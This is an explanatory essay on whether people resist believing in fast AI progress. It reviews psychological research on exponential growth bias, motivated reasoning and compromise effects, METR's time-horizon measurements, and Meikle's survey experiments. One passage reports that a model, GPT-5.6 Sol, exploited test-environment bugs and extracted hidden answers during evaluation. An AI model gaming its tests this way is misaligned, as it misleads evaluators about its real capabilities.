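# Do people resist believing in fast AI progress? The evidence on why moderate scenarios are preferred to accelerating ones

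## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) differ mainly in the speed of progress they predict. In a moderate scenario, AI improves and spreads steadily but does not surpass people in most work within a few years. In a rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses them at most demanding tasks in that time. Some writers and researchers claim that people find the moderate scenario easier to believe for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, and therefore underestimate how fast AI will progress. Evidence for or against this claim includes experiments on judgement, old forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and surveys of experts and the public.

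Much of the dispute concerns AI timelines, which are estimates of when a stated level of AI will exist. Most people have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 newsletter article, takes AGI to mean AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes it as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. Two people may give dates ten years apart simply because they have different milestones in mind, as the blogger Zvi also points out in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

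### Three versions of the claim

One version of the claim is that people miscalculate fast growth, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. Suppose AI can do software tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every seven months. After 35 months, it will have doubled five times, to 32 hours. Someone who instead adds an hour every seven months would expect only six.

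Another version is that people reject conclusions they dislike, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A translator may do the sum correctly and get 32 hours, yet find the thought of software doing her job so unbearable that she insists it never will. Nathan Meikle, a business professor who has run experiments on both biases, says in University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* that people think humans will remain superior to AI because they want this to be true.

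The remaining version is that people choose the middle position because it looks sensible. A manager reads a report with three scenarios, in which AI stalls, improves steadily or overtakes her staff within three years. She plans for steady improvement without weighing any of them. If the report had replaced the stall with a scenario in which AI overtakes her staff within one year, the three-year scenario would have been in the middle, and she might have planned for that instead.

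A calculator would help the person who thinks in equal steps but not the translator. The errors also differ in direction. Thinking in equal steps always makes growth look slower than it is. Motivated reasoning can also make it look faster, for instance to an investor who has bet on AI, and a preference for middle options can push estimates either way, depending on the range offered.

"Preferring" a moderate scenario is also ambiguous between what people want, what they believe and what they are willing to say. A nurse may want AI to develop slowly, believe it will develop fast, and tell her colleagues something in between to avoid sounding like a crank. Surveys often mix these up. A question about whether respondents would welcome fast progress measures wants, a question about its probability measures beliefs, and any answer respondents give under their own names is also a public statement.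 Meikle's remark does not separate wanting from believing. That one affects the other is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it requires measuring each separately. One of his sample questions asks participants to imagine AIs as intelligent as humans in 20 years and to rate how positive they feel about that future, but their answers would not show whether they expect it.

People can sincerely believe a forecast without feeling that it is real, and a survey would still count them as believers. In a comment on the blog essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, for example, a reader recalls projections of AI spending from early 2022 and writes that they believed the graphs but didn't really "feel" them.

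### Linear, exponential and accelerating growth

The quantities in this table all start at 1 and all reach 2 after a year.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Accelerating: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so its doubling time stays fixed, at one year in the table. In accelerating growth, the growth rate rises and the doubling time shrinks. People don't distinguish the last two in everyday speech, because an exponential quantity also gains more each year than the year before, but they lead to very different forecasts. They are also hard to tell apart early on, since the columns are identical after one year and a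 noisy measurement could still hide the difference after two.

The usual argument for expecting acceleration is that AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, looked for this effect inside the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR reported in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Faster growth in spending and other inputs also appears to account for much of the gain, an explanation that the writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes from the economists Alex Imas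 and Luis Garicano. So people who expect constant exponential growth and people who expect acceleration can both find support in the current record.

### From Kurzweil to 2026

The best-known early statement of the claim is *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Kurzweil (2001). He contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of technological progress, in which people assume that the current pace will continue, with a "historical exponential" view. Kurzweil argued that even sophisticated commentators project the present pace forward because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line and recent experience dominates memory.

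Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure requires each decade to run from its start at the rate it reaches by its end. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000. A rate that doubles every decade is ordinary exponential growth, but Kurzweil also claimed acceleration in the strict sense, with the doubling time itself getting shorter. He wrote that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. On his account, people could make two different mistakes. They could expect linear growth, or they could expect exponential growth but miss that the doubling time is shrinking.

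He also wrote that people tend to *overestimate* what technology can achieve in the short term, because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate it only in the long term. Later versions of the claim often omit the short-term part. A forecast that AI will change little in two years is not an example of the error he described.

Early readers raised two points that still apply. An essay in TCS Daily (2005) argued that if people really apply linear models to a nonlinear world, investors should consistently underestimate long-term growth, and shares should keep returning more than investors expected. This can be checked against actual returns. The essay suggested that such underestimation might explain part of the premium that shares earn over safer assets, but this is weak evidence because economists have other explanations for the premium, such as the higher risk of shares. *Review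 of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Kurzweil cherry-picked his examples and notes that plenty of technologies have violated his law. If so, expecting steady change is often correct and less obviously a defect.

The claim became common again once there was a popular exponential chart of AI. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* argues from a doubling of task length every seven months and compares doubters with commentators who dismissed Covid-19 while cases were few, a comparison the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser also made in 2025. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) uses the term "exponential blindness". By November 2026 some writers treated surprise as a symptom of this blindness. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better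 AI) argues that anyone who greatly revised their views after METR's report on Anthropic must have been mistaken before. That does not necessarily follow, because new evidence should sometimes surprise a careful person, and by Zvi's own account METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

### The time horizon

The chart behind most of these recent arguments plots METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human completion time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is much shorter. The horizon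 measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it; AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task.

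*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. After METR revised its task set in early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year.

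Since then the measure has come close to its ceiling. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden answers, and METR (2026) explained that the result depended heavily on how the evaluators scored those runs. Naam reports that by November Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, was estimating 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, but Todd extrapolated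 that figure from a capability index.

In the same month, METR extended its tasks to include longer and more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential improvement in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

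AI does much worse on everyday work inside AI companies than the chart suggests. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting in the AI's favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. But performance on this work is also improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so OpenAI's agents can complete nearly half of these tasks and still have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

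### Why a slow forecast is not by itself a bias

A person can understand exponential growth and still expect AI's exponential growth to end. Kurzweil wrote that any single method grows exponentially only until it exhausts its potential, and his argument for continued growth relied on new methods taking over. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid-19. The post that calculated tenfold annual growth predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

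We can't tell from the data when a slowdown will come. METR prefers an exponential curve because it has seen no slowing, but it also points out that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The Foundation for American Innovation offers a dispute over this question as an example of blindness. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in early 2026 that the trend was an S-curve about to flatten, and on the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that, in the Foundation's view, refuted them. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February model, began at 5 hours, below the roughly 6 hours that METR had estimated for the previous leader, so that model's result did not clearly refute them. The forecast of a plateau looks worse in light of later models, but people can be wrong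 about the shape of a curve without being biased.

Other doubters accept the curve but question what it measures. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of human testers is small and biased. If success on tidy, automatically scored tasks carries over poorly to ordinary work, the evidence supports a moderate forecast even if the horizon keeps doubling. A critic who calls that forecast biased has to show that something other than the evidence influenced it.

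### Three tests

The most direct test is to check whether forecasts whose date has passed fell short more often than they overshot. A lopsided record would show the direction and size of forecasters' errors, but not the cause. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher raises a forecast for 2026 after Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Someone who studies AI capabilities for a living seems unlikely to have miscalculated a doubling or refused to contemplate fast progress. Caution and bad luck would explain the miss equally well. AI forecasts also tend to fail together, because one unexpected advance can prove a hundred of them wrong, and those hundred failures then provide little more evidence than one.

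Detecting motivated reasoning takes an experiment that changes only how desirable the conclusion is. All participants see the same evidence about AI, but a random half are told the outcome would be good for them and the other half that it would be bad. If the second group rates the outcome as less likely, dislike has influenced belief. The difference doesn't show which group is closer to the truth, or how strong the effect is outside the laboratory. It is also easy to change more than desirability by accident. For example, a story in which AI takes everyone's job describes both a worse future and a more capable AI, so participants may be responding to the capability. A correlation between disliking advanced AI and expecting it later is weaker evidence, because a third factor, such as how much people use AI, could cause both.

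Researchers can isolate miscalculation by giving people a starting value and a growth rate, asking for the value at a later date, and comparing the answer with the correct one. Such errors are easy to make. Meikle's illustration is a penny that doubles 64 times, and the University of Kansas article gives the result as more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much. This test cannot show that people's forecasts of AI are too low, because in real life nobody supplies the growth rate or guarantees that it will hold, and someone who miscalculates may still be right to expect a slowdown.

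None of these tests isolates the habit of choosing the middle scenario. To isolate it, a researcher would have to keep the evidence fixed, vary the range of scenarios offered, and see whether people's forecasts shift with that range.

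## Psychological mechanisms found outside AI

Psychologists have run tests of this kind on loans, epidemics, card games and cameras, mostly before AI forecasts attracted much attention. How far the findings apply to AI depends partly on whether a forecaster guesses or calculates.

### Exponential growth bias

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on exponential growth bias. Participants saw a pollution index for five successive years, with values such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and predicted its value in the tenth year. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

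Participants behaved as if they were multiplying each year, but by far too little. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that most of them took account of only about a fifth of the exponent when they read numbers, and about 4% of it when they looked at a graph. For the series above, that means multiplying by roughly 1.2 or 1.04 a year instead of 2.7. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that showing people a longer series does not help.

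Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and urges researchers to read it more critically before citing it. One weakness of the task is that participants received five numbers, not a growth rate, and more than one curve fits those numbers. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five and reaches 4,353 in the tenth year. A participant who continued that curve correctly would still count among the 90%.

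*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used a different task, taken from American surveys in 1977 and 1983. Interviewers asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may answer 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35% because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Ninety-eight percent of respondents underestimated the rate. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other characteristics. But this is a correlation, and the answers also depend on beliefs about typical interest rates and skill at multi-step arithmetic.

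Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured the bias more directly. They described it with a formula that has one parameter, *a*, for accuracy. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at rate *r* in each period, the person perceives its final value as

$$\prod (1 + a\,r) + \sum (1 - a)\,r$$

with the product and the sum both running over all the periods. When *a* = 1, the sum is zero and the product is the correct compound growth. When *a* = 0, the product is 1 and the person just adds up the growth rates, which gives a straight line. For values in between, it is as if part of each gain went into a savings account and the rest went under a mattress.

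If a time horizon of one hour doubles every four months for two years, there are six periods with *r* = 1 in each, because doubling is growth of 100%. A person with *a* = 1 correctly expects 2⁶ = 64 hours. With *a* = 0.5, the formula gives 1.5⁶ + 6 × 0.5, or about 14 hours, and with *a* = 0 it gives 1 + 6 = 7 hours.

The size of the error also depends on how someone describes the trend. Doubling every four months is the same as growing eightfold every year, but the yearly description has only two periods in two years (*r* = 7 in each) instead of six, so there is less compounding to overlook.

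| Accuracy (*a*) | Expected horizon if told "it doubles every four months" | Expected horizon if told "it grows eightfold a year" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 hours | 64 hours |
| 0.6 | 19 hours | 33 hours |
| 0.5 | 14 hours | 27 hours |
| 0 | 7 hours | 15 hours |

The median American in Levy and Tasoff's representative sample had an *a* of 0.6. About a third had an *a* of 0, and 96% were below 1. Participants answered online, could use any calculator and earned money for accuracy. Education made no difference, and neither did a simple graph meant to correct the error.

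The formula also implies that the bias makes people underestimate growth most when progress accelerates. In the earlier table of growth patterns, the exponential column reaches 32 after five years, and a person with *a* = 0 expects 6, about a fifth of the true value. The accelerating column reaches 720, and the same person expects 16, about a fiftieth of the true value.

Early in the pandemic, Covid-19 cases grew exponentially, and people had good reason to follow the numbers. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online experiments with Americans in March 2020. In one, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They overestimated the early numbers and underestimated the later ones, so their estimates of growth were 45.7% too low. In another, some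 participants first read three sentences warning that people forget the spread speeds up and explaining that cases double every three days. This partly corrected their estimates.

In the remaining experiment, all participants were told the current number of cases and the doubling time, and estimated the number of cases 15 days later. Those who also had to estimate the number for every third day along the way gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number. Both kinds of help also increased support for social distancing.

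Instruction does not always work this well. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, cite other experiments in which teaching people about the bias had almost no effect. In their own experiment, with 459 Swiss students, knowing about the bias did not protect people from it, but rewording the question reduced it. Every student read about a country whose 974 cases would grow to about a million in 30 days. When the question gave the growth as 26% a day, 90% of students underestimated the final number, and the median answer was 15,000. When it gave a doubling time of three days, 67% underestimated it, and the median was 256,000. By Levy and Tasoff's formula, the median student's accuracy rose from about 0.3 to 0.74.

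Other students had to say *when* the country would reach a million cases. Their median answer was 30 days, which was exactly right. Only 21% of those who knew the doubling time thought it would take longer.

This result counts against the idea that exponential growth bias explains slow AI timelines. The bias was weakest when growth was described by its doubling time and people were asked a "when" question. AI progress is usually described that way, and a timeline answers a "when" question. The comparison isn't perfect, because the students had a numerical target, whereas nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI.

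Exponential growth bias supports the version of the claim in which people miscalculate, and Meikle's experiments apply it to AI. The bias should hardly affect a forecaster who fits a curve and lets a computer extend it, but a calculator only helps people who realise that they need to compound. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* distinguishes arithmetic slips from conceptual errors, which a calculator can't fix, and finds that participants greatly overrate their own accuracy. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) finds that people are also overconfident in their ability to solve such problems with a spreadsheet.

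An expert might also extend the trend correctly and then lower the result because it looks too high, which can be sensible. Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers reported in 2013 that people flatten steep trends but steepen shallow ones, which suggests that they adjust their forecasts towards the kind of trend they have learned to expect. Most things that grow exponentially eventually run into limits, and Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that a curve that levels off may describe long-run growth better. Some errors in laboratory tasks may therefore come from a habit that works well elsewhere.

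### Motivated reasoning

In the experiment on past Covid-19 cases, conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, although political views should not affect arithmetic ability. Lammers and colleagues point to President Trump's remarks playing down the virus, which may have left conservatives with worse information. Conservatives may also have disliked what fast growth implied, such as lockdowns.

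*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, gives the standard account of how such dislikes affect belief. Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to construct a justification for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and that their wishes influence which memories and rules of inference they use. If they can't find a plausible justification, they give up the conclusion. In one of her experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine puts women at risk of a disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while men's consumption made no such difference.

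On this account, a translator who can't bear the thought of AI doing her job would accept that AI can now do longer tasks. But she would remember every clumsy machine translation she has had to repair, and conclude that the tests don't resemble real work. That may be a good argument. The sign of motivated reasoning is that she would have examined it more critically if it had supported the opposite conclusion.

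In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) found in six studies that people expect others' views on subjects such as politics, science and entertainment to move towards their own. The effect was larger than the well-known tendency to think that others already agree. It also appeared when participants bet money on the future popularity of politicians. The studies suggest that people who dislike AI will expect the public to turn against it, and perhaps to slow it down through regulation. But because the studies concern opinions, they don't show that these people will expect the technology itself to stall.

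Experiments that change only how desirable an outcome is have found weaker effects than one might expect. In the classic design, people know what share of a deck is marked and predict whether the next card will be marked. They say yes more often when a marked card would win them money than when it would lose them money. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed this research in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* and found that desirability had little effect on the probabilities people state. When the odds are close to even, wanting an outcome may change a yes-or-no guess without changing the probability a person assigns to it.

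Fear of an outcome may even make it seem more likely. Joachim Vosgerau argued in *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?* (2010) that having a stake in an outcome makes it seem more likely, whether people want it or dread it. If so, a translator who fears AI might expect it to replace her sooner than it will. But an outcome 20 years away might arouse little desire or dread, since construal level theory holds that people think about distant events more abstractly.

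Motivated reasoning of the kind Kunda described is hard to find in card games, because the odds are known and leave little room for interpretation. Sport leaves more. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) followed fans of American football through a season and found that they were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months of results as after four weeks. AI forecasting has more in common with football than with cards, but fans choose their own teams, so the study can't separate the effect of wanting a team to win from other differences between fans.

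Motivated reasoning supports one version of the claim, that people reject conclusions they dislike. Calculating a forecast only partly protects experts from this bias, because they still have to choose which tasks to measure, which years to include and whether to assume a slowdown. When several choices are defensible, a forecaster can reach a welcome answer without making an arithmetic mistake. But experts don't all want the same answer. For example, a researcher who has spent ten years warning about rapid AI progress would suffer damage to her reputation if progress turned out to be slow.

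### Slow updating

Forecasts can lag behind events even without miscalculation or wishful thinking. The psychologist Ward Edwards illustrated this in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag contains 700 red and 300 blue chips, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. An experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The task is to estimate the probability that they came from the mostly red bag.

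Most people say between 70% and 80%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives 97%. The odds start at 1 to 1. Each red chip multiplies them by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. Someone who answers 75% has moved only to 3 to 1, as if the surplus had been about 1.3 red chips instead of four. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

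Suppose a forecaster expects time horizons to double every seven months, and a year of results makes a doubling time of four months much more likely. If she updates as Edwards's participants did, she might move to six months. Her next forecast will then also underestimate progress, and she will have to raise it again. Repeated revisions in the same direction are a sign of slow updating, because a forecaster who had already used all her evidence could not predict which way she would revise next.

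Slow updating would explain why people underestimate fast progress, but it doesn't fit any of the three versions of the claim. The forecaster started with a moderate scenario and is abandoning it too slowly, but not because she prefers it. If she had started with a rapid scenario and progress had stalled, she would have been just as slow to notice.

Edwards's conclusion is open to several objections. People may revise their beliefs correctly but avoid writing down numbers close to 100%. They may also treat the chips like everyday evidence, which often comes from unreliable sources that repeat each other. This caution makes sense for AI, since improvements on five similar benchmarks are not five independent pieces of evidence.

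A more serious objection is that people often revise their beliefs too much. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in the 1970s that people who read a vivid description of a person largely ignore how common that type of person is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, offers a way to reconcile the findings. It reports that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. People who make this mistake would overreact to one disappointing product launch, which is weak evidence about the speed of AI progress, and underreact to several years of consistent measurements, which are strong evidence.

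Bayes' rule gives the right answer to the chip problem, but AI forecasters can't apply it so easily, because nobody can say exactly how much more likely a new result is under one scenario than under another. Professional economic forecasters have the same difficulty. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found that their average forecast changes too slowly, while Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found that individual forecasters typically overreact to news. Both can be true, because forecasters notice different things, and news that only a few have noticed barely moves the average. The same could happen in surveys of AI researchers, so a median that changes slowly does not show that individual respondents change their forecasts slowly.

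### The pull of the middle option

Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, asked people to choose between two cameras that cost about $170 and $240. Half chose each. Other participants could also choose a $470 camera, and 57% of them chose the $240 one. This is the compromise effect, in which an option gains share by becoming the middle one. If people already knew which camera they liked best, adding a more expensive one could not have increased the $240 camera's share. Simonson had found earlier that the effect tends to be stronger when people expect to justify their choice to others.

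A manager who plans for the middle of three AI scenarios seems to be doing the same thing as a shopper who picks the middle of three cameras. But choosing a camera is a matter of taste, and a shopper who is unsure of her own can reasonably treat the range on offer as a hint about what is normal, whereas the question of how fast AI will progress has a correct answer. The compromise effect is therefore much weaker evidence that people believe the middle scenario than that they plan for it or endorse it in public.

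Experts may also favor middle options. They have to defend their published forecasts to colleagues, and Simonson found a stronger effect when people expected to justify their choices to others. Calculation helps if an expert reports whatever her model produces. But if she runs a slow, a medium and a fast model and presents the medium one as her best guess, she is choosing the middle of three options, like the people who chose the mid-priced camera.

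Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that when people assign probabilities to a list of options instead of picking one, they start by giving each option an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the list divides up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people judge why a car might fail to start. Participants who saw a full list of causes gave "all other problems" about 8%. When the researchers removed several causes from the list, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but participants gave only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for the missing causes.

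The effect on an AI forecast could be large. Suppose a forecaster believes that a rapid scenario has a 10% chance, but her answer falls halfway between that belief and an equal share for each option. If a survey lists a stall, a moderate scenario and a rapid one, the equal share is 33%, and she answers about 22%. If the survey divides the rapid scenario into three by date, rapid progress has three of the five options, and her answers for them add up to 35%. If it divides the moderate scenario into three instead, she gives rapid progress 15%.

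In all three surveys, partition dependence makes the respondent forecast faster progress than she believes in. It pulls probabilities towards equal shares among the options, not towards the middle option. With three options, it raises the forecast probability of any scenario that people consider less than one-third likely. For most people who doubt that AI will progress rapidly, that includes the rapid scenario. Partition dependence can make forecasts slower than people's beliefs only if they think rapid progress is fairly likely or the survey offers many slow options.

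Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. An AI researcher who works out her own probabilities before seeing the options, then adds them up to fit the survey's categories, will probably avoid it. Mathematical skill won't help her if she fills in the survey by intuition.

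## Experiments on how people judge AI progress

Meikle's doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), applied two of these mechanisms, exponential growth bias and motivated reasoning, to AI. He predicted that people would underestimate AI because they misjudge exponential growth, and that they would reject the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they accepted the premises. He ran six studies, each with 213 to 909 American participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for money. He paid them between 10 and 30 cents.

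### What people think AI can already do

In September 2017, Meikle gave 213 people a list of 12 tasks and asked in what year computers or robots had become, or would become, able to do each one. Participants could also answer "never". In his judgment, AI had already done the first four tasks in this table, had arguably done the next four, and had not done the last four.

| Task | Median answer | Year AI did it | Answered "never" |
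|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2020 | 2015 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2030 | 2016 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2020 | 2017 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2020 | 2017 | 5% |
| Produce music that passes as human | 2030 | Arguable | 30% |
| Translate as well as a human | 2025 | Arguable | 15% |
| Write programs comparable to human ones | 2030 | Arguable | 15% |
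| Write news articles that pass as human | 2030 | Arguable | 29% |
| Host a game show | 2030 | Not by 2017 | 26% |
| Organise a fundraiser | 2050 | Not by 2017 | 41% |
| Write a blockbuster screenplay | Never | Not by 2017 | 52% |
| Found a religion | Never | Not by 2017 | 73% |

More than half of the participants thought that each of the four completed tasks still lay in the future. This is good evidence that many people had not kept up with AI, but it is little evidence of how people judge exponential growth, because knowing whether a machine has won at poker requires no extrapolation. The poker program Libratus had beaten four professionals in a 20-day tournament only that year, so someone who missed the news and guessed 2020 was off by three years.

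The choice of tasks also made underestimates of AI easier to find than overestimates. Anyone who is wrong about a task AI can already do is underestimating it, so participants could overestimate current AI only on tasks it could not yet do. The median answers for those tasks show no sign of overestimation, which is mildly in Meikle's favour, but a median doesn't show how many people overestimated AI. Meikle also asked participants for a range of years that they were 90% sure contained the right one, but he doesn't report these ranges, so we can't tell whether the people who gave late dates were confident or just guessing.

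The cancer item is doubtful for another reason. The dissertation's main evidence is a television report about IBM's Watson, which proposed the same treatments as doctors for 99% of 1,000 patients. Proposing treatments for cancer patients is a different task from identifying which type of cancer they have. Without that item, the median answers for completed tasks were three to five years late.

In Study 2, Meikle expected laypeople to predict human-level AI later than experts had. Each of 388 participants answered one of two questions taken from earlier expert surveys. The first came from Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller, who had received answers from 170 of the 550 AI experts they contacted. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The second came from Seth Baum and colleagues, who had asked 21 people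 at a 2009 conference on AGI when a computer would pass the Turing Test. To pass, the computer had to hold a typed conversation for an hour without the human questioner being able to tell that it wasn't a person.

| Milestone and respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, laypeople | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
| High-level machine intelligence, experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
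| Turing Test, laypeople | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Turing Test, experts | 2020 or 2022 (the dissertation gives both) | 2040 | 2075 |

Meikle reports finding no support for his hypothesis. The medians mostly show the opposite, with laypeople expecting both milestones earlier than the experts did. He ran no significance tests because he did not have the experts' individual answers.

The comparison is rough because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and the laypeople in 2017, after several years of rapid progress in AI. Experts asked in 2017 might have given earlier dates. Meikle adds that the experts may have been less accurate than the laypeople. People who work on a problem may dwell on its obstacles because they know them well, or they may be too hopeful because they want to solve it. Study 2 can't show who was right, but these laypeople did not expect slower progress than the experts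 did, contrary to the theory's prediction.

It also weakens Meikle's inference from Study 1 that people who are unaware of what AI can do now will probably be surprised by what it does later. People from the same website gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most human professions by 2021, only a year after the median participant in Study 1 expected it to win an image-matching contest. Different people answered the two surveys, but if the groups were similar, being out of date about AI did not lead to late forecasts. *High-level machine intelligence* reports a similar result from another survey of the American public, in which respondents saw a 54% likelihood that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human within ten years.

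### Guessing at compound growth

In Study 3, Meikle asked 455 people to imagine that a bank paid a fixed return on a $1 deposit. Each participant saw one of six growth rates and the balance for the first few years, then guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years. Meikle told them not to use a calculator or scratch paper.

| Growth per year | Correct balance, year 20 | Guessed too low | Correct balance, year 40 | Guessed too low |
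|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | $45.26 | 79.2% |
| 25% | $87 | 79.5% | $7,523 | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1 million | 92.3% | $1.1 trillion | 94.9% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 98.6% | $5.8 sextillion | 98.6% |
| 500% | $3.7 quadrillion | 98.6% | $13 nonillion | 94.5% |

At 10% growth over 20 years, the errors were not very lopsided. The median error was $3.73, the same error someone would make by adding ten cents a year and answering $3. At 50% growth and above, almost everyone guessed too low.

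Meikle had predicted that people would become less accurate as growth got faster, and he measured accuracy as the dollar difference between the guess and the correct answer. That measure almost guarantees the predicted result. If everyone guessed half the correct balance, they would miss by about $3 at 10% growth and by half a million dollars at 100%, although their judgement would be equally good in both cases.

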